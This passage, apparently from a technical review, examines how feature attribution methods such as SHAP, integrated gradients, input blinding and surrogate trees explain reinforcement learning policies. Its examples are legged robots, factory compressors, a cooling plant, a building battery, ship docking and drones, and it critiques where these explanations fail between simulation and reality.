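| Result also depends on | The replacement value | The training settings and luck |
| Practical use | Preparing for a sensor failure | Choosing sensors before training |

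Attribution scores describe the existing agent, so blinding that agent to a feature tests them more fairly than retraining a new agent without it. For the retrained Hopper agents, the correlation between the original importance values and the new returns was 0.21, whereas it would be negative if losing a more important feature lowered returns more. Engelhardt and colleagues write that no correlation should be expected after retraining. An engineer who wants to leave a sensor out of the next version of a robot therefore can't rely on the sensor's low score under the current policy as evidence that a new policy won't need it.

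### Can a ranking identify the inputs for a new agent?

Yu and colleagues nevertheless used their ranking from integrated gradients for this purpose, and it worked fairly well. Their robot was a simulated A1, a four-legged robot the size of a small dog. The table shows which four of the nine input groups made up around 80% of the total importance, and how a real robot would obtain each group.

| Group | Inputs | Among the top four? | Source on a real robot |
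|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 12 | Yes | Sensors in the motors |
| Direction of gravity | 3 | Yes | Inertial sensor |
| Linear velocity of the body | 3 | Yes | Estimate from leg movements and acceleration |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 | Yes | Inertial sensor |
| Joint velocities | 12 | No | Sensors in the motors |
| Joint torques | 12 | No | Torque sensors |
| Foot positions | 12 | No | Calculation from the joint positions |
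| Foot contact | 4 | No | Force sensors in the feet |
| Position of the body | 3 | No | Estimate from a camera and an inertial sensor |

Yu and colleagues then trained new policies with only the most important groups for each skill. The policy for getting up after a fall received joint positions and the direction of gravity, 15 inputs instead of 64. The trotting policy also received the body's linear velocity, and the bounding policy received all four groups. Averaged over five performance measures, the new policies reached 94.7% of the full-input policies' performance in getting up, 99.1% in trotting and 93.7% in bounding.

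Policies that received only the five less important groups did much worse at the two gaits. Their forward speed was 11.7% of the full policy's in trotting and 5.9% in bounding, and their heading accuracy was 57.3% in both. The policy that Yu and colleagues selected for the getting-up test performed about as well as the others, although far fewer training attempts succeeded. The less important groups probably contain enough information about the robot's posture for it to get up, but in a form that is harder to learn from.

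The ranking held up when Yu and colleagues varied the pace of the gaits from 1 to 5 strides per second, and on rough ground with blocks up to 3 cm high. The robot also learned two new gaits, pacing and galloping, with the same inputs as for bounding. *Acrobotics* (2025), which trained policies for a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, provides some independent support. It replaced one kind of input at a time with zeros during training, and performance dropped most without the linear velocity of the body, the joint positions or the previous action. The previous action wasn't one of Yu and colleagues' nine groups.

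But the percentages from the A1 don't isolate the effect of the inputs. The policies with fewer inputs began their training runs in a few poses that Yu and colleagues designed for each skill, while those with all inputs began in random poses. The designed poses make learning easier, so they may have made up for some of the missing information. A cleaner comparison would give both kinds of policy the same starting poses.

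A drop of 6.3% in the average of the five measures could also conceal a drop of about 30% in one of them. For the gaits, the measures cover torque, forward speed, heading, body height and body orientation, and a robot that stood still could do well on all of them except speed.

The ranking also leaves out the most important input for trotting and bounding, a clock signal made up of two numbers that mark the current point in the stride. When Yu and colleagues included it in the calculation, it had 28% of the total importance for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than any group in the table. Without it, the robot didn't learn a regular gait. They left it out because it doesn't come from a sensor. That is reasonable for choosing sensors, but it means the 80% is a share of the importance of the remaining inputs only.

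Finally, a low rank can mean that an input is redundant rather than irrelevant. The joint positions and the direction of gravity determine where the feet are relative to the body, so a new policy that doesn't receive foot positions loses no information. If an engineer removed the joint positions instead, the foot positions might become important.

### From inputs to sensors

The blinding experiment and the A1 study both took place in simulators, where a fall only lowers the reward. Suppose hiding feature A slows a robot by 20% in every run, while hiding feature B has no effect in 80% of runs but topples the robot at the start of the other 20%. The average return drops by about the same amount in both cases. On a real robot, losing feature B could lead to expensive repairs, while losing A would only be a nuisance. An engineer choosing sensors for a robot should therefore record how often it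 falls, as well as its average performance.

A robot may also need a low-ranked feature to estimate a high-ranked one. The A1's simulator supplied the body's linear velocity, but no sensor on a typical legged robot measures it directly. Software usually estimates it from the movement of the legs whose feet are on the ground, assuming that those feet don't slip, so it needs data on which feet are touching the ground. An engineer who removed the contact sensors because of their low rank could make the velocity estimate, one of the policy's most important inputs, less accurate.

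Yu and colleagues suggest combining their ranking with data on the noise of each sensor, and training a network to estimate unreliable quantities from reliable ones. Khadiv, Meduri and colleagues took a similar approach in *Learning Locomotion Skills from MPC in Sensor Space* (2023) with Solo12, another simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned several gaits using only sensors that measure its own movement, without the cameras or laser scanners that normally keep such estimates from drifting. For jumping and bounding, training the estimator separately from the policy worked better than training a single network for both.

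According to the 2024 review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, legged robots typically don't use raw sensor readings because they are noisy and inaccurate. An input's importance in a simulator may therefore reflect a cleaner signal than the real robot will receive.

### What later hardware tests found

A noisy input can be worse for a policy than no input. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, studied a $300 four-legged robot whose motors report only their positions and take 76 milliseconds to carry out a command. They added increasing amounts of noise to the 36 joint inputs (positions, velocities and efforts) and compared the resulting gait with the gait when all 36 were set to zero. The noisy readings preserved the normal gait better than zeros did up to a noise level of about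 0.2 radians, above which zeros were better.

Weddington and colleagues then measured the noise on the physical robot. It was 0.101 radians for joint positions, so those readings were still useful, but 3.17 radians per second for joint velocities, which they consider far too high.

Most of the velocity noise follows from the position noise. The robot calculates velocity by subtracting consecutive positions and multiplying by 25, the number of readings per second. If the errors in the two positions are independent, the error in the velocity is

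√2 × 0.101 × 25 ≈ 3.6 radians per second

which is close to the measured value. A policy that relies on exact joint velocities in a simulator would receive something quite different on this robot.

Comparing 3.17 with 0.2 exaggerates the problem because the two numbers have different units. A joint that swings 0.3 radians to each side 2.8 times per second, the rate of the robot's gait, reaches a speed of about 5.3 radians per second. The noise is then 60% of the highest velocity, compared with 34% of the largest position. Velocity is still the noisier input, but its noise is not 16 times too high. Adding noise only to the velocities would give a proper threshold.

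Only six of the policy's 60 inputs came from real sensors: the angular velocity of the body and the direction of gravity. A small network predicted the joint readings from the commands, and the input for the body's linear velocity was zero. The robot still walked in every direction that the researchers commanded. Linear velocity ranked high for the A1, but a difference between the policies may explain why the cheap robot could walk without that input. Its policy had a memory and had learned to produce a steady rhythm by itself, because its training included the long delay. The robot couldn't measure its linear velocity, so nobody knows how much better it would have walked with that input.

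de Kam, Shahabi and Della Santina (2026), in *SENSE-STEP*, carried out a test closer to blinding on a physical robot. Their soft four-legged robot moves by air pressure and holds on to the ground with suction cups, which also measure the force on each foot. They replaced the readings from the inertial sensor and the feet with random noise. With the real readings, the robot was 17% faster on flat ground and 56% faster on a slope of 5 degrees.

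The need for sensors depended on the terrain, and a test on flat ground alone would have made them look much less useful. De Kam and colleagues replaced both kinds of sensor reading together, so the test doesn't show which kind mattered more. Random noise may also have disturbed the policy more than a constant would have, as the results from the $300 robot suggest. Learning also seems to have helped in ways that didn't depend on these sensors. The policy with real readings beat a fixed, preprogrammed gait by 41% on flat ground and 91% on the slope. If all these comparisons used the same runs, the policy with noise was still about 20% faster than the fixed gait on both surfaces.

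Terrain may also explain why foot contact ranked low for the A1 but helped in *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control* (2025). That study trained simple policies on inertial readings, either alone or with foot contact or force readings, then tested them on ground with bumps up to 55% of the robot's height. The policy with contact readings walked the full 100 metres most often, followed by the one with force readings and then the one with neither. The bumps in the A1's terrain were at most 12% of its standing height. The A1's policy also had joint positions and other inputs that may already provide much of the information a contact sensor would add.

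No published study seems to have withheld each feature in turn from the policy on a physical robot and compared the results with attributions from the same robot. Such a test is feasible if a harness catches the robot when it falls. The engineer could first run the test in a simulator with the robot's measured noise and delay and its estimation software, then repeat the most important cases on the robot. These should include features with low attributions, because a feature that the policy has kept nearly constant can score low even if the policy needs it.

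## What have attributions shown for buildings, factories and vehicles?

Researchers have explained policies for air compressors, a cooling plant, a building's battery, a drone and a ship. Most of the results are what an engineer would expect. The compressor policy, for example, responds mainly to air pressure. But none of the explained policies had controlled the real system, so the explanations describe how the policies behave in a simulator, in a replayed log or in states that the researchers made up.

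### Air compressors in a tool factory

Many factories run tools on compressed air. Compressors fill a tank that the tools draw from, and a controller has to keep the pressure high enough without wasting electricity. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a factory with three 30-kilowatt compressors, one fixed-speed and two variable-speed.

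All the training took place in a simulator that Bezold and colleagues set up with about two weeks of factory measurements. It calculates the pressure at the next step as

p_next = p + p × ΔV / V

where p is the present pressure, ΔV is the air supplied minus the air consumed, and V is the storage volume, about 5 cubic metres. The policy receives the pressure, each compressor's output level and a demand forecast for the next 5 to 25 seconds. The reward penalizes electricity costs, excess pressure and frequent switching.

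Bezold and colleagues explained the policy in three ways. They held the pressure at each of five values and raised the forecast demand to see when the policy would switch on more compressors. They averaged the absolute gradients over 800 random states. They also calculated SHAP scores for 120 random states, with 1,024 others as the background.

Pressure ranked first among the inputs with both gradients and SHAP, and the first forecast value usually ranked second. Low pressure and high forecast demand both raised the compressors' output, as they should.

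The random states may exaggerate the importance of pressure, because a good controller keeps the pressure close to its target. Suppose the command is f − 3p, where f is the forecast demand and p is now the pressure's deviation from the target, both in the policy's scaled units. If each feature's values are evenly spread over its range, its mean absolute score is the absolute value of its weight times its range, divided by four.

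| | Range of p | Range of f | Score of p | Score of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| States in operation | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0 to 1 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

The pressure range in the first row is roughly the study's, but the other numbers are invented. The ranking reverses even though the policy is the same. The hand-made states have a similar problem. Their pressures ran from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, but the system's upper limit is 8 bar, so these states mostly show how the policy would react in an emergency.

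The compressor levels ranked low, and Bezold and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that they explained the sum of the three commands. If a high level on compressor 1 makes the policy lower that compressor's command by 0.2 and raise another's by 0.2, the two effects cancel and the level scores zero. Scores for each command would show that the policy had moved load between compressors. The network also has a memory, but a random state has no history, so the scores can't show how much the policy relies on earlier readings.

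After only five rounds of training, one compressor's level had the highest attribution score. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are meaningful only once a policy has learned to control the system. But the scores may have been correct, since a barely trained network may respond most to that input. In that case, they would be a useful warning that the policy wasn't ready.

The trained policy has not run the real compressors, but when tested on one day from the factory's records, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller because it kept the average pressure lower.

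### What is real in a replayed log?

The 4% comes from replaying a log. At each step, the simulator reads the demand from the record and calculates how the plant would respond to the policy's action:

x_next = f(x, a, d)

Here x is the plant's state (such as its pressure or temperature), a is the action, d is the recorded conditions (such as demand and weather), and f is the simulator. Only d comes from real data, because the recorded pressures resulted from the old controller's actions and no longer apply once the policy acts differently.

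For the compressors, this means the top-ranked feature is calculated. If the real storage volume were 4 cubic metres instead of 5, the same surplus of air would raise the pressure 25% more than in the simulator. The policy would then encounter different pressures, so its actions and their attributions would change.

The recorded conditions may also depend on the old controller. More air escapes through leaks when the pressure is high, so part of the recorded demand would have been lower under the new policy. In a replay, it is easy to use the demand that actually followed as the "forecast", but no real forecast is that accurate. Bezold and colleagues leave forecast errors to future work.

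The best quantities to replay are those that the controller can't influence. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* provides a log of such quantities for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The log covers August 2024 to December 2025 at one-minute intervals and contains heat and electricity demand, energy prices, emissions factors, outdoor temperature and production mode.

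A policy has controlled this heating network for three days. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares it with the usual rule-based controller:

| | Rules, simulation | Policy, simulation | Rules, real network | Policy, real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation from permitted temperatures (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
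| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation, the policy cost 18% less than the rules, but on the real network it cost about 4% more. This happened although the engineers had calibrated the simulator with real measurements, and its total electricity and gas use over two days came within 6% and 5% of the measured values. The real tests were short and began from different temperatures, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a calculated saving of 4%, like the one for the compressors, could easily disappear in practice.

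The study didn't calculate attributions, but it shows why a correct explanation might not have warned the operators. In both simulation and real operation, the policy kept a heat store constantly in use, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never turned on the second of two combined heat and power units. An attribution might have explained this pattern equally well in both settings, yet the real temperatures strayed much further than the simulated ones.

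### A cooling plant on one hot day

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), a related group in Darmstadt, applied SHAP to a policy for controlling a cooling system in the metal industry. They trained and tested the policy on a simulated copy of the plant. According to *AI control makes industrial cooling more energy efficient*, engineers build such copies from technical specifications and measurements, and must first find and correct faulty or missing data.

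The plant can release heat to the outside air through cooling towers or use electric chillers to produce colder water. Every two minutes the policy receives 36 features: 18 temperatures, 15 operating states, the outdoor temperature, the humidity and the electricity price. It outputs 13 commands for pumps, towers, chillers and valves. Energy costs were 29% lower than with conventional rules in the training year and 15.7% lower in the following year, which was not used for training.

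Stobert and colleagues used KernelSHAP with a random sample of states from a full simulated year as the background. They explained the policy's decisions on a single hot September day from the training year, when it saved 40%. The day was therefore unusually favourable, and the scores may not show what the policy relies on when it saves less.

The analysis focused on the decision to turn on one of the two chillers. The temperature of the water returning from production ranked first, followed by the opening of a heat exchanger's valve, the state of one cooling tower, and the temperature of the tower water entering the heat exchanger.

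Surprisingly, warmer water from production made the policy less likely to turn on the chiller. Stobert and colleagues explain this by the temperature difference between the production water and the tower water. If the production water is much warmer, heat passes easily between them and the towers can remove it, but if the difference is small, the chiller has to help. The scores fit this explanation, since the production temperature counted most strongly against the chiller when the tower water was cool. An engineer could test it by raising both temperatures by two degrees in a recorded state. If the policy responds to the difference, its decision should stay roughly the same.

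Electricity price and weather ranked near the bottom. Weather still affects the plant because hot, humid air warms the tower water. But the policy receives the water temperature directly, so KernelSHAP attributes the effect to that temperature instead. The low score for price may mean that the policy ignores it, but one day is too little to tell. The software could also have contributed to the low scores. If Stobert and colleagues used a recent version of SHAP with its default setting, at least 26 of the 36 features scored exactly zero at every step.

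They don't report any test in which the policy ran the real plant, and they plan to explain more days and other seasons.

### A battery with one summer of data

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from 24 June to 25 September 2024 from an office building on a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany. The building has solar panels and a battery, and the policy decides how strongly to charge or discharge the battery. Butt and colleagues trained policies with six algorithms on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

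They filled gaps in the data by repeating the last measured value. This is harmless for a few minutes but can create false states over longer periods. If the solar readings stopped at noon and resumed at 9 p.m., the policy's input would combine full sunshine with evening prices and demand. An engineer should mark the filled values and leave long gaps out of both the background and the explained states.

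Butt and colleagues decided against SHAP, arguing that its scores are unstable because a policy depends on sequences of states and actions. They used decision trees instead, although their trees also treat each state separately. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the battery is more than 90% full, to determine whether to charge, discharge or do nothing.

The A2C algorithm produced the best policy, with a profit of €568 over the existing controller. Its tree relied mainly on the battery's charge level, the battery's power, the current price, the price forecast for 30 minutes ahead, and humidity. But when the tree controlled the battery in the replay, it earned only €29. The tree therefore didn't capture most of what made the policy profitable, partly because it couldn't set how strongly the battery charged.

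The battery's power is a questionable input. Butt and colleagues use the same symbol for this feature and for the logged power of the real battery, but a different symbol for the power that results from the policy's actions. If the policy did receive the logged values, it could use information about the old controller's actions that would no longer exist once the policy took over.

They also removed one feature at a time, retrained the policies and compared the profits in euros:

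| Feature removed | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| Charge level | −294 | −368 |
| Solar output | 357 | 62 |
| Price | 31 | 310 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |
| Demand | 591 | 436 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |
| Price forecast | 332 | 212 |

The charge level is clearly important for both algorithms. The other results are harder to believe. Removing humidity hurt A2C almost as much as removing the price, while PPO did better without either. Much of this could be luck in training. Butt and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the best reward, and these included the random seed, which sets the chance events in training. The table also has only one result per case. Training each version with 10 or 20 seeds would show which differences are real.

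### Did the battery explanation hold for simulated data?

Butt and colleagues also used EnergyPlus, a building simulator, to generate a year of synthetic data. PPO's tree was very similar on both datasets. A2C's tree was much simpler on the synthetic data and relied mainly on the charge level and solar output, while price and humidity were no longer major factors.

It isn't entirely clear whether the policies were the same. The methods section describes the synthetic data as training data, but according to the results section, the researchers did not retrain the policies and only fitted new trees. If the results section is right, the best policy got a different explanation only because it acted on different data. Butt and colleagues take the similar PPO trees as evidence that the learned policy is reliable, but the A2C trees are evidence against this.

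Different time steps may explain part of the change. The measured data have four forecast values for the next hour, which suggests 15-minute steps, while the synthetic data have one value per hour. A price forecast for 30 minutes ahead therefore has no direct counterpart in the synthetic data. Using the same time step for both would make the comparison fairer.

One summer of measurements also can't show what the policy would do in winter. Butt and colleagues report that Germany averages 262 hours of sunshine in August and 42 in December. One of the policy's inputs is the month, which ranged only from 6 to 9 in the measured data. In December the policy would receive a 12 for the first time and much less solar power, and its response could be arbitrary. The synthetic year includes a winter, but its building demand and solar output are calculated, and the study reports no test on the real battery.

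### A ship and its stand-in

The battery trees are surrogates, simple models that imitate a policy in a form people can read. Researchers in Trondheim, Norway, had earlier used surrogates to explain a ship's docking manoeuvres in real time. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021), a policy steered a simulated vessel to its berth from up to 400 metres away. The policy received nine features, including the distance to the berth, the vessel's velocity and the nearest obstacle, and controlled three thrusters.

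KernelSHAP was too slow for this purpose, so they built a linear model tree. Such a tree divides the possible states into regions, and each region has its own weighted sum for every command. The policy controls the ship while the tree runs alongside it. The score of feature i in the current region is

wᵢxᵢ / Σ |wⱼxⱼ|

where w is a weight, x is a feature's value, and the sum covers all features.

The first tree had 681 regions and, when it steered the ship itself, crashed about 3% more often than the policy. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) improved the method by making the tree split on position first, then on obstacles, then on velocity. A tree with 312 regions reproduced the policy's commands with an average error of about 2% of each command's range. They also designed a simpler display for crew members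 that combines the nine features into four groups.

The scores have several weaknesses. They don't account for the splits that led to the region, and there are no scores if the command is constant within a region. A feature with a value of zero also scores zero. The distances to the berth are close to zero when the ship arrives, which is the most important moment of the manoeuvre. The first study found that the obstacle features scored highest at that point and described this as correct, because those features were changing while the distances stayed almost constant. But the formula would have given the distances low scores however much the policy relied on them.

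A surrogate can also match the policy in every simulated state and still be wrong about it in other states. Suppose a sideways thruster follows the policy a = −y − 2v, where y is the sideways distance from the berth and v is the sideways speed. In the simulator the ship always approaches smoothly, with v = −0.25y. The tree can then fit the policy perfectly in simulation with a = −0.5y, which omits v.

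| | Simulated approach | Real approach in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance y | 2 | 2 |
| Speed v | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy's command | −1 | −3 |
| Tree's command | −1 | −1 |

The tree's command is wrong in the wind, but its explanation was already wrong in the simulator, where it attributed nothing to speed. Testing the tree on new simulated runs wouldn't reveal this, because speed and distance would still be correlated. This is a realistic concern for the docking tree, since the vessel was simulated without wind or other external forces.

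KernelSHAP avoids this error because it calls the policy itself. An engineer using a surrogate can compare its commands with the policy's at every step and hide the explanation when they differ too much. The first tree differed most from the policy in runs where the policy failed, so Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large difference could trigger an alarm. Matching commands still don't prove that the weights are right, as the simulated approach in the table shows. Adding artificial states in which speed and distance vary independently would help separate their effects in the tree.

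### A drone that flew with a different network

An early study included a real flight, but with a different network from the one it explained. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Aouf and Song (2020) trained a drone policy in the AirSim simulator to fly around large stones to a goal 70 metres away, which it reached about 75% of the time. The policy's inputs were a depth image, which records the distance to objects, and six numbers describing the drone's movement and its position relative to the goal.

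He et al. applied Deep SHAP to 20 simulated flights with 2,858 time steps. Features from the depth image contributed most to forward speed, and the angle to the goal contributed most to steering. The software also described each command in words, such as "slow down" or "turn right".

These words can be misleading because they compare the command with a fixed reference instead of the drone's current speed. The reference is 3.71 metres per second, which the policy commands when the drone has just taken off with no obstacle ahead. A command to speed up from 1 to 2 metres per second would therefore be described as "slow down". The explanation for the first step of one flight was "slow down", although the drone had presumably barely started to move.

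For the real flight, He and colleagues trained a new network in Gazebo, with trees as obstacles. The network controlled only forward speed and steering, while the drone flew at a fixed height. The drone avoided a real tree and reached its goal, but its commands oscillated, although they had been smooth in simulation. He and colleagues suspect that the drone's dynamics and camera images differed from those in simulation. They had no attributions for this flight, and the AirSim scores couldn't explain it because they came from another network. Attributions for the recorded steps of the real flight could have shown whether the oscillation came with changes in the image features or in the measured speeds.

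Most later work on vehicles was done in simulation. He et al. followed up with a journal article, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning* (2021). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* applied SHAP to a simulated car that had to obey speed limits on a single-lane road.

Remman and Lekkas found that their simulated TurtleBot3 often turned away from obstacles for understandable reasons, but also relied on laser readings that made no sense to a person. They suspect the policy may have adapted too closely to the map where they recorded the data. An engineer could check this before testing a real robot by moving the walls in the simulator and seeing whether the robot still finds its way.
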